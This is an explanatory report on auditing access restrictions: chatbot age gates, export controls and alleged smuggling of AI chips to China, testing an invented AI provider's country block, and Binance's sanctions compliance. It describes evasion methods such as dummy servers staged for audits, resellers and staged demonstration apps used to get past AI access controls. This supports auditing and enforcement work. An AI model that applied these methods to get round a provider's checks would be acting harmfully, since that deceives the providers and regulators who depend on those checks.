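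In Britain, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran an AI "nudification" site, £50,000 for having no adequate age check. It is easier to prove that a site has no age check than that its check is poor. By July 2026, Ofcom had opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services then introduced age checks or blocked British users.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority stopped the companion chatbot Replika from processing Italian users' data, noting that the app didn't block people even when they declared that they were minors. In 2025 the authority fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million and found that the age checks Luka had added were still deficient. It had also fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly over missing age checks. OpenAI contested that decision, so it is not a settled finding of fault. Italians who verify their age for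 ChatGPT may now have to provide both a selfie and an identity document.

### Signs of a sham age gate

The easiest warning sign to find is a birth-date box that lets anyone retry immediately. It could be the result of carelessness, since the designer may have wanted to help people who mistyped the year. That is less believable if the company's records show thousands of users changing their age from 13 to 18 within a minute, and nobody fixed the box after seeing those records. Blocking retries for a few days would take little work, and adults who mistyped could use another check.

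eSafety found that some platforms already had age-prediction models but chose not to use them to enforce the ban. A model built for advertising might be good at telling teenagers from pensioners but bad at telling 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, and privacy law might restrict its reuse. A company that held back for either reason should be able to produce a test or legal advice from the time. Some platforms had also failed to adopt age signals from app stores, in some cases after arguing for years that app stores should do more to check ages.

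Growth targets are useful evidence because companies usually want them to be accurate. A service that openly allows teenagers may have a legitimate target for attracting them. But if a chatbot excludes under-18s, and its safety team reports 10,000 suspected minors while its marketing team counts 80,000 users in secondary school, the company has reason to know that its gate is failing, much as Zhao did from Binance's monthly reports on American customers. If managers' bonuses also depend on those 80,000 users, the failure is unlikely to be due to neglect.

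Uneven standards of proof can also suggest that an age gate is a sham. When a parent reported that a child was under 16, some platforms demanded evidence such as a lawyer's letter, but they asked for less when someone claiming to be a parent vouched that the child was old enough. Platforms need protection from malicious reports, but they could get it by treating a report as a reason to check the user's age, as some do, instead of making the parent prove the child's age.

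### The privacy case for lighter checks

Every method except the birth-date box collects sensitive information about adults to find children. Face and document checks create images that someone could steal, and prediction requires the provider to analyse how everyone uses the service. Five of the social media services in Ofcom's sample checked age only when users tried to reach adult content, partly to collect less data.

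Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how such data can outlast the purpose a company collected it for. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the assets for sale included users' chats, IP addresses and the risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged. The states said the proposed deal did not limit what the buyer could do with this data, although the company had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money. A court hearing on the sale was due on 7 and 8 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

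Heavy checks can also send people to worse services. Ofcom tracked 58 pornography sites. Traffic fell sharply at those that introduced age checks, while 10 of the 17 without checks gained visitors. Teenagers who lose access to a supervised chatbot might similarly move to one with no safeguards. The risk is smaller if the first chatbot keeps them in a restricted version, as ChatGPT does.

These reasons justify matching the strength of the check to the risk. A chatbot that helps with spreadsheets may need little more than a birth date, while one that offers sexual roleplay needs stronger proof of age. The same reasons don't justify ignoring information the provider already has, since it can block an immediate retry or act on a user's statement that they are 14 without collecting new data. A provider that chooses a light check to protect privacy can also say publicly that the check is light.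 If it tells parents that children cannot get in, it can't use privacy to excuse not checking.

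## What chip smuggling shows about sellers who check their buyers

An age gate has to sort millions of people cheaply, but a company that sells advanced AI chips has far fewer buyers and may earn millions of dollars from one order, so it can afford to visit a buyer's premises and count the machines. Under US rules, it is also expected to ask questions when an order looks suspicious. Smugglers still get chips into China, in some cases allegedly with help from the seller's own staff.

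### What export rules ask of a seller

The United States requires a licence to send its most powerful AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these export controls, and several of its rules depend on what the seller knows about the buyer and the intended use.

Under these rules, wilful blindness counts as knowledge. The definition quoted by NYU Compliance & Enforcement includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and investigators can infer that awareness from a seller's "conscious disregard" of facts it had or its "willful avoidance" of facts.

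Under BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, a seller can generally rely on what the buyer says if nothing looks wrong. If there is a warning sign, which BIS calls a red flag, the seller has to ask who will use the product, where and for what. If the answers don't explain the red flag, the seller should refuse the sale or take the matter to BIS. BIS also tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by having sales staff ask customers not to mention the final destination.

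The official list had 29 red flags in May 2026:

| Subject | Red flags |
|---|---|
| Buyer's behaviour | Reluctance to state the end use; evasive answers about re-export; little business background; cash payment where the terms call for financing; ignorance of how the product performs; no interest in routine installation, training or maintenance |
| Delivery | Vague dates or out-of-the-way destinations; a freight forwarder as final destination; an abnormal route; packaging that does not suit the shipment |
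| Fit between buyer and product | A product that doesn't suit the buyer's business; one that doesn't suit the country's technical level; military or satellite parts far beyond what the country's equipment needs; advanced equipment for a basic chip factory; equipment for advanced chips that the buyer denies it will make |
| True user | An uncertain owner or user; managers who overlap with a blacklisted company; a new buyer for something designed for a blacklisted company; owners under restrictions |
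| Military goods and advanced computing | Likely re-export of military or satellite goods to embargoed countries; past advertising of advanced chip-making; work for supercomputer companies in embargoed countries; plans for restricted supercomputers or chips; very large AI chips made for companies based in those countries; foreign chip-making equipment with certain components; a factory joined to an advanced chip factory |
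| History of the goods | Doubt about an earlier licence; a request to service goods that someone has altered for a more advanced use |
| Computing services | Help with training a controlled AI model for a company based in most foreign countries |

BIS has suspended the entry on restricted owners until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). If a seller knows that a restricted company owns part of a foreign buyer, that entry would require the seller to find out how large the stake is.

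### The Supermicro-linked indictment

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert American AI servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* emphasizes that everything in the indictment is an allegation. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of a US server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor.

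According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls "Company-1", to order servers as though for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

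Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

The manufacturer's compliance team responded to the growing orders by putting holds on shipments and beginning audits, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying.

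For a company audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of nonworking replica servers. The real ones had already gone to China. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

Gerut (2026) reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that Liaw had pleaded not guilty by May 2026. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. In November the Justice Department's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) counted 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations but mentioned no convictions.

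### Employee fault and company fault

Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. According to Gerut's *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (2026), the company said the alleged conduct broke its policies and controls, and it put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended Sun's contract. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later wrote that the three had deceived the company. Liaw resigned from the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation into the affair and the wider export-compliance programme.

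The indictment partly supports the company's account. The alleged scheme used thousands of replicas to fool the compliance team, which would have been unnecessary if the team had agreed to ignore violations. If the allegations are true, at least some people at Supermicro meant the control to work, and colleagues defeated it. By contrast, Binance's chief compliance officer helped get Customer A its exemption.

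But Liaw was a director, so his knowledge is harder to separate from the company's than a junior salesperson's would be. BIS warns that a company can be liable for what a single employee knows, and that failing to pass that knowledge to senior officials can be a form of self-blinding. In July 2025, for example, Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay $95 million and admitted that employees had transferred sensitive chip-design technology to a Chinese university.

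An auditor would want to know who could lift a compliance hold. If compliance staff released the shipments because they believed the false leases, they were victims of the fraud. But if a sales executive could overrule them, the company would be at fault for giving that power to someone with a reason to use it, even if nobody else there knew about the smuggling.

Liaw had resigned from all his positions in 2018 after an internal investigation connected with the company's accounting, and had rejoined the board by the end of 2023. Accounting problems are weak evidence about export controls, but they are still a reason for a company to check how much influence a returning executive has over compliance staff.

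### Failed orders and successful smuggling

In another case from March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with seeking controlled chips from a California hardware company for shipment to China through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. One of them allegedly placed a $170 million order in October 2023 for 750 servers, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence. Gerut reports that the order failed because of an unnamed company's compliance controls. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed.

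Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two people from Supermicro, over illegal exports of servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Prosecutors wrote that company staff must visit any client buying more than eight high-end AI servers, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The prosecutors called the Nvidia manager the "key figure" responsible for authorising the release of the chips. Visiting the client does little to prevent smuggling if the person who approves the sale is part of the scheme.

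Some of the defendants had set up a company in Japan that helped to move eight of the servers, the most a client could buy without a visit. The match may be a coincidence, but if a seller applies such a threshold to each buyer separately, smugglers can avoid a visit by splitting their orders among several buyers. The seller could instead add up the orders of buyers who share an address, a director or a source of money.

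Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Supermicro said its own cooperation led to the arrests of its two former employees. If Supermicro's records show that it reported the problem before investigators contacted it, that would be good evidence that it wanted its controls to work.

Nvidia argues that its due diligence has led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. The Thailand case fits that argument, although the control that stopped the first order may have belonged to another company. Other cases are less favourable, including one in Florida, where prosecutors said smugglers used a fake property company as a front:

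| Case | Allegedly reached China | Failed or stopped | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro-linked | At least $510 million of servers in about three weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Thailand | None stated | Orders for 750 and 500 servers | A company's controls, for the first order |
| Florida | 400 chips | 10 supercomputers and 50 chips | Law enforcement |
| Taiwan | 74 servers | 56 servers | Not stated |

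Failed orders show that the checks can work, but not how often they do. In the Taiwan case, 74 of the 130 servers (57%) got through. We can't use that figure to estimate how much of Nvidia's sales are smuggled, because one group of defendants is not a fair sample and nobody can count the smugglers who were never caught. Sellers also don't deserve credit for every failed attempt, since law enforcement stopped the last two in Florida.

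Nvidia also says that smuggling is pointless because the company does not service or support diverted systems. If the allegations in the Supermicro-linked case are true, this policy did not deter the buyers. But it could help Nvidia detect smuggling, because a lack of interest in routine maintenance is one of BIS's red flags. Nvidia could look for customers who buy very large systems and never ask for help with them.

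### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had never acknowledged this in public, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

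Senators were especially interested in Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had bought Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Huang testified that he learned of the investigation that year, NPR reported. In May 2025, the month of his "no evidence" remark, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

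Huang may have believed what he said in May 2025, since an investigation doesn't prove smuggling. But if he already knew of the investigation, he was much too confident in saying there was "no evidence". He could have said that Nvidia had not confirmed any diversion.

Huang's current defence is narrower. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he says he believes the company never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was diverting them to China or would do so. But a seller can violate export law even if it is only aware of a high probability of diversion, so Huang's statement could be true without settling whether Nvidia broke the rules.

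A Justice Department official said on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The statement carries some weight because the department is leading the Megaspeed investigation, but that investigation is still open.

*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that it stopped selling to Megaspeed voluntarily, and that the government never formally told it that it needed a licence for those sales. Stopping before the government requires it is a sign of good faith, but a weaker one here because the request for records had arrived the month before.

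The date is also uncertain. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter testified that he directed the company to block sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. The two dates may refer to different steps, and shipping records for the months between them would show whether Megaspeed received anything. Teter also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that distribute its products about a later block on related companies. If so, those companies could have kept buying Nvidia's chips from a server maker. The committee's Republican majority, which is investigating Nvidia, wrote this summary, and it quotes little of Teter's testimony.

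The same summary says that in 2025 Teter might not have regarded a failure to locate up to 50 advanced chips as a sign of smuggling. In a data centre with many thousands of chips, that could be a counting error. But Huang also told the Senate that Megaspeed had been unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of its chips, which would make the discrepancy harder to dismiss.

Jensen Huang also had an undisclosed personal relationship with Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. An auditor would want to know who made decisions about Megaspeed's account, though the relationship does not show that the company got special treatment. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he told House investigators that he could not recall what due diligence Nvidia had done on Megaspeed and that Teter was responsible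 for it. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto told him she did not know whether his ignorance was "willful blindness or just plain incompetence". Nvidia's file on Megaspeed would be better evidence on that point than his memory, because it would show when staff raised concerns and what replies they got.

### Lessons for AI access

An inspector who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers may accept a warehouse of dummy servers, but switching on a few machines would expose them. The warehouse was suspicious in itself, since a company that has spent billions of dollars on AI servers would normally want to use them. A reseller of AI models could also stage an inspection, by showing the provider a demonstration app with strict identity checks while most of its customers use another route. The provider can check for this by comparing the demonstration with the reseller's actual traffic.

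An order larger than the buyer could plausibly use is evidence that somebody else will use the product. The servers in the Thailand order cost about $227,000 each ($170 million ÷ 750). At that price, Company-1's $2.5 billion would buy about 11,000 servers. If each drew 10 kilowatts, together they would need 110 megawatts, enough for a large data centre. A forged lease might satisfy a seller who asks only about floor space, but a power supply of that size involves an electricity company and large monthly bills.

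An AI provider can make the same comparison. Suppose Tanager, the invented Singapore company, says it has 20 programmers but uses as much computing as 2,000 typical ones. It may be reselling access, or its programmers may be running automated agents all night. Heavy use doesn't prove a breach, but like a red flag under the export rules, it is a reason to ask for an explanation. The provider can then check that explanation against Tanager's requests. Agents working on one company's software should keep returning to the same code, while a reseller's customers would send thousands of unrelated tasks.

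Because insiders allegedly took part in chip smuggling, an auditor should also consider that a leak at an AI company may be the work of an employee acting against management's wishes. An account manager who earns commission, for example, might mark a suspicious customer as cleared. The auditor would then judge the company's good faith by whether it had let sales staff clear their own customers, whether anyone reviewed the clearances, and what it did when it found out.

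### Chips that report where they are

Nvidia has developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology that Huang said would help to verify the identity and location of chips beyond its immediate customers. In his written statement, he did not explain how it works. One general way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key stored on the chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a computer in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back. The chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out mainland China.

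A VPN can disguise an IP address but cannot make a signal arrive sooner. A dummy server could not reply at all without the secret key. But a slow reply is ambiguous, because network congestion also causes delays, and a chip kept offline for honest security reasons looks the same as a hidden one. The method also fails if someone extracts the key.

Huang told senators that some customers or countries might not accept Fleet Intelligence. A government might reasonably object to an American company tracking its computers, so a refusal doesn't prove smuggling. But a seller that offers the check and never asks why a large customer declined it would be ignoring a useful warning.

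The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips. It was still pending in May 2026, when Gerut listed it among eight bills on advanced AI and export controls. Huang's remark in December suggests the checks were still voluntary then. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

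### Where the comparison fails

Once a chip is sold, the seller may never learn who uses it. When Huang was asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said it was difficult to identify the end users because "they're not my customers". The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, receives every request and can refuse the next one. If Nvidia learns that a buyer is a front, it can stop future shipments but cannot switch off the servers already in China. Anthropic or OpenAI can close a front company's account the same day, so a long delay after discovery is harder for them to excuse.

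AI providers' advantage over chip sellers has limits. Relays hide who wrote a request, and a provider may have agreed not to keep some customers' data. Closing an account does not recover answers that a rival has already used to train its own model. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download is in much the same position as a chip seller, since it cannot see who runs the copies.

Data centre operators that rent out chips fall somewhere between the two. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chair, Senator Tim Scott, citing reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A chip in Singapore would pass a location check even while a company in Shanghai was using it. The operator could notice this, because it has to give the customer a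 login and knows how much computing the customer uses, though it may not know what for.

The BIS rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, puts more responsibility on these data centres. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. The rule should make it harder to use a front like Company-1, but an honest Malaysian university must now get a licence too. The government has chosen to accept more false blocks where sellers cannot reliably tell honest buyers from fronts.

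## How an auditor can test a restriction

An auditor who inspects only what an AI provider chooses to show can be fooled, just as a chip seller can be fooled by a buyer's dummy servers. The auditor can reduce this risk by working in a fixed order: first the provider's exact claim, then tests from outside, then the provider's own records, and finally its staff's explanations. An auditor who hears the explanations first may be influenced by them when reading the records.

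Suppose an AI provider called Lapwing excludes Country X. Its website says it blocks users there and closes any reseller accounts it finds.

### Fix the claim

The auditor first writes down what Lapwing has committed to, because similar sentences can mean different things. "We prohibit access from Country X" describes the terms of use and stays true even if everyone there can get in. "We block access" describes a control. "We close resellers' accounts when we find them" describes what staff do after the control has failed, so the auditor can test it only against internal records.

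The written claim also needs a start date and a list of the products and sales routes it covers. If Lapwing's promise covers its chat app but not the cloud platforms that resell its model, a leak through a cloud platform doesn't break the promise, though customers may have understood it more broadly.

The auditor and Lapwing should also agree on what counts as getting in. A tester might open an account, receive three answers and lose the account an hour later. Lapwing would want to count that as a successful block, while a critic would call it a leak. Either definition is defensible if both sides adopt it before the test. One reasonable rule is to count an account as a leak if it still works after seven days.

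### Try the restriction from outside

Testers need the provider's written permission, because its terms usually forbid this kind of testing. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies' terms and enforcement discouraged independent safety research, because researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. They proposed that companies commit to not punishing good-faith research. If the law forbids serving Country X, the testers may need the regulator's permission as well as Lapwing's.

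Lapwing's board can permit the test without identifying the test accounts to the team that runs the block. If the team knew which accounts they were, it could watch them more closely than others.

The auditor needs several groups of testers. One group connects from Country X without hiding anything, and if many of its members get in, the block hardly exists. Another uses only methods that an ordinary customer could find and buy, and some of its members will probably get in even if the provider is honest. A comparison group of people entitled to access, including some with foreign bank cards or company VPNs, shows how often the provider blocks people it should let in.

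Testing an age gate's face check requires the faces of real teenagers, so the auditor needs consent from them and their parents. The test should end once the account opens, before a teenager sees anything the gate is meant to block.

Few testers can afford to pose as large customers, so the auditor has to look for special treatment in the company's records.

### What 60 failed attempts prove

Suppose 60 testers try to get past Lapwing's block and all of them fail. Lapwing still couldn't conclude that its leak rate is zero, because 60 testers could easily miss a small leak. If the true leak rate were 2%, there would be about a 30% chance that all 60 failed (0.98⁶⁰).

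The usual way to state the uncertainty is to find the highest leak rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. At 95% confidence, that is the rate *p* at which 60 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

- (1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05
- *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

So the test can't rule out a leak rate of up to about 5%. As a shortcut, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n* when none of *n* attempts succeeds. To bring the limit below 1%, Lapwing would need 299 attempts without a success.

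The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. If ten testers share an office connection and a batch of payment cards, Lapwing's software may refuse all ten for the same reason. If the 60 attempts consist of six such groups, and each group passes or fails as a whole, the auditor has only six independent results, and the upper limit rises to about 39% (1 − 0.05^(1/6)).

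The true leak rate is also uncertain when some testers get in. If 12 of 60 do, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. An auditor should therefore be cautious about ranking a provider with a measured rate of 15% above one with 25% on tests of this size.

Even a large test measures only the methods the testers used. Professional resellers are more skilled than most testers, and someone who connects openly from Country X is less careful than most customers trying to evade the block. The auditor should always name the group a result describes, such as "20% of testers using easily available methods", because another auditor can't repeat a finding reported only as "a 20% leak rate".

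### Compare what the provider knew with what it did

The auditor next collects Lapwing's flags. A flag is any record that should have made staff look at an account, such as a software alert, a support ticket or a report from outside the company. For each one, the auditor finds out what happened next. Four measures cover most of what matters:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
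| Leak rate in tests | Successful attempts by excluded testers ÷ all their attempts | Applying it to evaders with different skills |
| Share of flagged accounts acted on | Accounts closed, restricted or cleared for a recorded reason ÷ all flagged accounts | Counting an unanswered warning email as action |
| Median time from flag to action | The time by which staff have acted on half of the flagged accounts | Leaving out accounts that are still open |
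| The same figures by customer revenue | Separate results for small and large customers | Reporting only the overall figure |

Calculating the median from closed accounts alone can reverse a result. Suppose Lapwing flags ten accounts, closes four of them after two days and has still not decided on the other six after 200 days. The median for the closed accounts is two days, but the median for all ten is more than 200 days because more than half are still undecided.

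Overall figures can also conceal leniency towards the customers who pay most. In the next table, Lapwing and a second invented provider, Dunlin, each flag 1,000 accounts in a year:

| Provider and customers | Flagged | Acted on within 30 days | Share acted on | Median time to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapwing, small | 950 | 855 | 90% | 3 days |
| Lapwing, large | 50 | 45 | 90% | 6 days |
| **Lapwing, all** | **1,000** | **900** | **90%** | **3 days** |
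| Dunlin, small | 950 | 890 | 94% | 3 days |
| Dunlin, large | 50 | 10 | 20% | Over 90 days |
| **Dunlin, all** | **1,000** | **900** | **90%** | **3 days** |

Lapwing and Dunlin could both publish the same 90% and the same three days. But suppose a small customer pays $1,000 a year and a large one $500,000. The flagged accounts at each provider then bring in $25.95 million a year. After 30 days, the accounts Lapwing has not acted on bring in about $2.6 million of that (10%), compared with $20.06 million (77%) at Dunlin.

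Dunlin may have an honest explanation. A large account can have hundreds of users in several countries, so a person has to review it, while software can close a small account. The contract may require notice before Dunlin closes the account. The police may have asked Dunlin to leave an account open while they investigate. Large companies also route their traffic through VPNs, so more of the flags against them may be false alarms.

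To test whether complexity or revenue explains the long reviews, the auditor can look at customers that are complicated but pay little, such as universities on a heavy discount. Complexity is a good explanation if their reviews take as long as those of the large customers, but probably not if Dunlin finishes them in a week. The files should also show work in progress, because in a real review somebody asks the customer for documents, reads the answers and sets a date for a decision.

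A provider that wanted to protect its largest customers might not flag them. The auditor should therefore run Dunlin's own detection rules over the raw login and payment data and compare the results with the list of flags. A random sample of unflagged accounts is also useful, but if the auditor draws it from a list the company prepared, it may miss accounts the company left out. Binance's first outside review, for example, excluded every customer who had not passed an identity check.

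### Read the exceptions, then ask about them

Most companies that grant exceptions keep a list of them. For each entry, the auditor wants to know who asked for the exception, who approved it, why, when it ends and how much the customer pays.

The auditor then compares the list with the software that enforces the block, because an engineer can exempt a customer or a whole country in the code without adding the exemption to the list. If BitMEX's blocking rule exempted American addresses, as prosecutors alleged, anyone who read the rule would have quickly found the exemption.

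Interviews work better after this, because the auditor can ask about particular accounts. Almost everyone will say yes when asked whether they enforce the block, but it is harder to answer "Why did this account stay open from March to November?" without saying something the auditor can check. Support staff, fraud analysts and former employees are often more informative than executives. It is useful to ask any of them when they last wanted to close an account and couldn't. Managers and company lawyers should not be in the room, though an employee may want their own lawyer.

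An auditor can next examine pay and growth targets. If a salesperson at Dunlin earns a 2% commission, cutting off one customer who spends $500,000 a year would cost that salesperson $10,000 a year, which matters if sales staff can approve their own customers.

Sales forecasts can be more revealing. If Dunlin flagged 40 large accounts in March, and in June its finance department forecast full revenue from them for the following year, somebody expected the accounts to stay open. The finance staff may not have known about the flags, so the auditor would ask whether anyone who approved the forecast knew.

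Finally, the auditor compares the company's public statements with internal reports from the same period. If Lapwing told a parliamentary committee in May that it "quickly closes" resellers' accounts, the median time to close an account in April shows whether that was fair. The date matters because a statement can be true when the company makes it and false a year later.

### Combining the evidence

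Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why some findings should count for much more than others. An auditor starts with the odds that the restriction is a sham, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each finding. This ratio is the probability of the finding if the restriction is a sham, divided by its probability if the restriction is genuine.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of restrictions like Dunlin's are shams, so the starting odds are 1 to 9, or 0.111. The auditor makes three findings:

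- The restriction leaks. Almost all restrictions do, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.05.
- Dunlin left flagged high-revenue accounts open. Suppose 80% of companies running a sham do this and 10% of other companies do, because of neglect or slow reviews. The ratio is 8.
- Someone falsified customers' countries in the records. Suppose this happens at 25% of companies running a sham and 0.5% of others. The ratio is 50.

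| Finding added | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a sham | Probability of a sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.111 | 10% |
| The restriction leaks | 1.05 | 0.117 | 10% |
| High-revenue accounts stayed open | 8 | 0.933 | 48% |
| Falsified country records | 50 | 46.7 | 98% |

The leak that started the investigation hardly changes the estimate. Given the open accounts, the restriction is about as likely to be a sham as not. That is enough to justify investigating further, but too weak to support an accusation.

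Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent once we know whether the restriction is a sham, but they may share a cause. A dishonest salesperson at an otherwise honest company might change the country recorded on a few big accounts so that nobody closes them. The auditor would then find both falsified records and open accounts, but one person's fraud would explain both.

So the auditor should ask how common falsified records are among honest companies that have already left large accounts open. Suppose the rate is 5% instead of 0.5%, while the rate for shams stays at 25%. The third ratio then falls from 50 to 5, and the final probability from 98% to 82%. If the two findings were the same fact reported twice, the third ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 48%.

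The result also depends on how common shams are assumed to be before testing. If only 1% of restrictions were shams, the original three ratios would give 81%. Nobody has counted sham restrictions among AI providers, so no auditor can defend a starting estimate to within a few percentage points, and reporting a "98% probability of bad faith" would be falsely precise. The method is more useful for deciding what to examine next. An auditor with one week left should spend it on the country records, because finding them falsified would change the estimate far more than another successful test account would.

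Evidence in the company's favour goes into the same calculation. If honest companies were five times as likely as companies with sham restrictions to report a problem before anyone asked, a voluntary report would have a ratio of 0.2 and lower the 98% to 90%. An auditor who checks for many signs of bad faith must also count the ones that are absent, or any company with enough records will eventually look guilty.

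### Binance under two monitors

A monitor is an outside firm that supervises a company after a settlement and reports to the authorities. Binance has had two since 2024. The Justice Department selected the consulting firm Forensic Risk Alliance for three years, and the Treasury selected the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell for five, according to a letter from ten members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The Treasury's settlement gives its monitor access to Binance's books and records. If Binance breaks the terms, it could have to pay a further $150 million, which the Treasury suspended in 2023.

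In February 2026, while both monitors were in place, Schwartz and Weiss reported that Binance's own investigators had found more than $1 billion flowing to entities tied to Iran between March 2024 and August 2025 (*Binance fires top investigators who claim to have uncovered evidence*, 2026). They based this on unnamed sources and internal documents. At least five of the investigators lost their jobs from late 2025 onwards, though the reporters could not determine exactly why.

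Ten days later, two newspapers published more details, which The Block summarised in *Binance denies firing investigators over reported $1.7 billion crypto flows to Iran* (2026). *The New York Times* reported that about $1.7 billion had moved from two Binance accounts to entities linked to Iran, and that people in Iran had accessed more than 1,500 accounts. One of the two accounts belonged to Blessed Trust, a Hong Kong payments firm that also worked for Binance. Its director said the firm had not knowingly helped anyone break sanctions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a second Hong Kong company, Hexa Whale Trading, had moved about $500 million.

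The amounts add up if Blessed Trust moved the other $1.2 billion, the figure in Hughes Hubbard's *Jeremy Paner Discusses Sanctions Compliance Lessons* (2026), a law firm's summary of a later *Times* article. The House members' letter instead attributes the whole $1.7 billion to Blessed Trust. Binance's investigators had found Blessed Trust after tracing transactions to an address it shared with a company on a US export blacklist. Paner, a sanctions lawyer, told the *Times* that shared addresses are a sign of possible evasion. Comparing addresses is an easy check for any company that holds them.

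Binance disputes the central allegations. It told The Block that it dismissed nobody for raising concerns, that its internal review found no evidence of sanctions violations in the transactions, and that having "detected and reported suspicious activity" showed its controls were working. It has also sued *The Wall Street Journal* over earlier reporting, according to Starling Insights.

Binance has a point about detection. Investigators who find a suspicious network are doing what a compliance team should do, and an auditor who treated every discovery as proof of failure would encourage companies to discover less. But an auditor also needs to measure how long the accounts stayed open after they were found. Public reports don't give the date of every flag and closure, though they give a rough timeline for one customer. Protos' *Binance served Iranian national days before he was sanctioned,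 report* recounts the *Journal*'s finding that one account stayed open for at least 15 months although Binance had flagged it several times. One slow closure could have a special explanation, so an auditor would want to see how long similar accounts stayed open.

Binance also said that its direct exposure to the four largest Iranian crypto exchanges had shrunk to about $0.11 million by January 2026. Two years earlier it had been $4.19 million, so the fall was about 97%. That may be a real improvement, but the figure doesn't cover the reported $1.7 billion, because that money allegedly travelled through Hong Kong companies and not directly to or from those exchanges. An auditor who had fixed the claim at the start, for example as "Binance does not serve customers in Iran", would not accept this figure as a test of it.

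Accounts in Iran are a more direct test, since Binance says it bans Iranian users. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) cited press reports that compliance staff had found 2,000 accounts associated with Iranian entities, and the House members added that Binance's chief executive had reportedly declined to act on them. A login from Iran may belong to a traveller, so some of these accounts may not be breaches. Binance would have had to review them to find out, and the reports suggest that it didn't.

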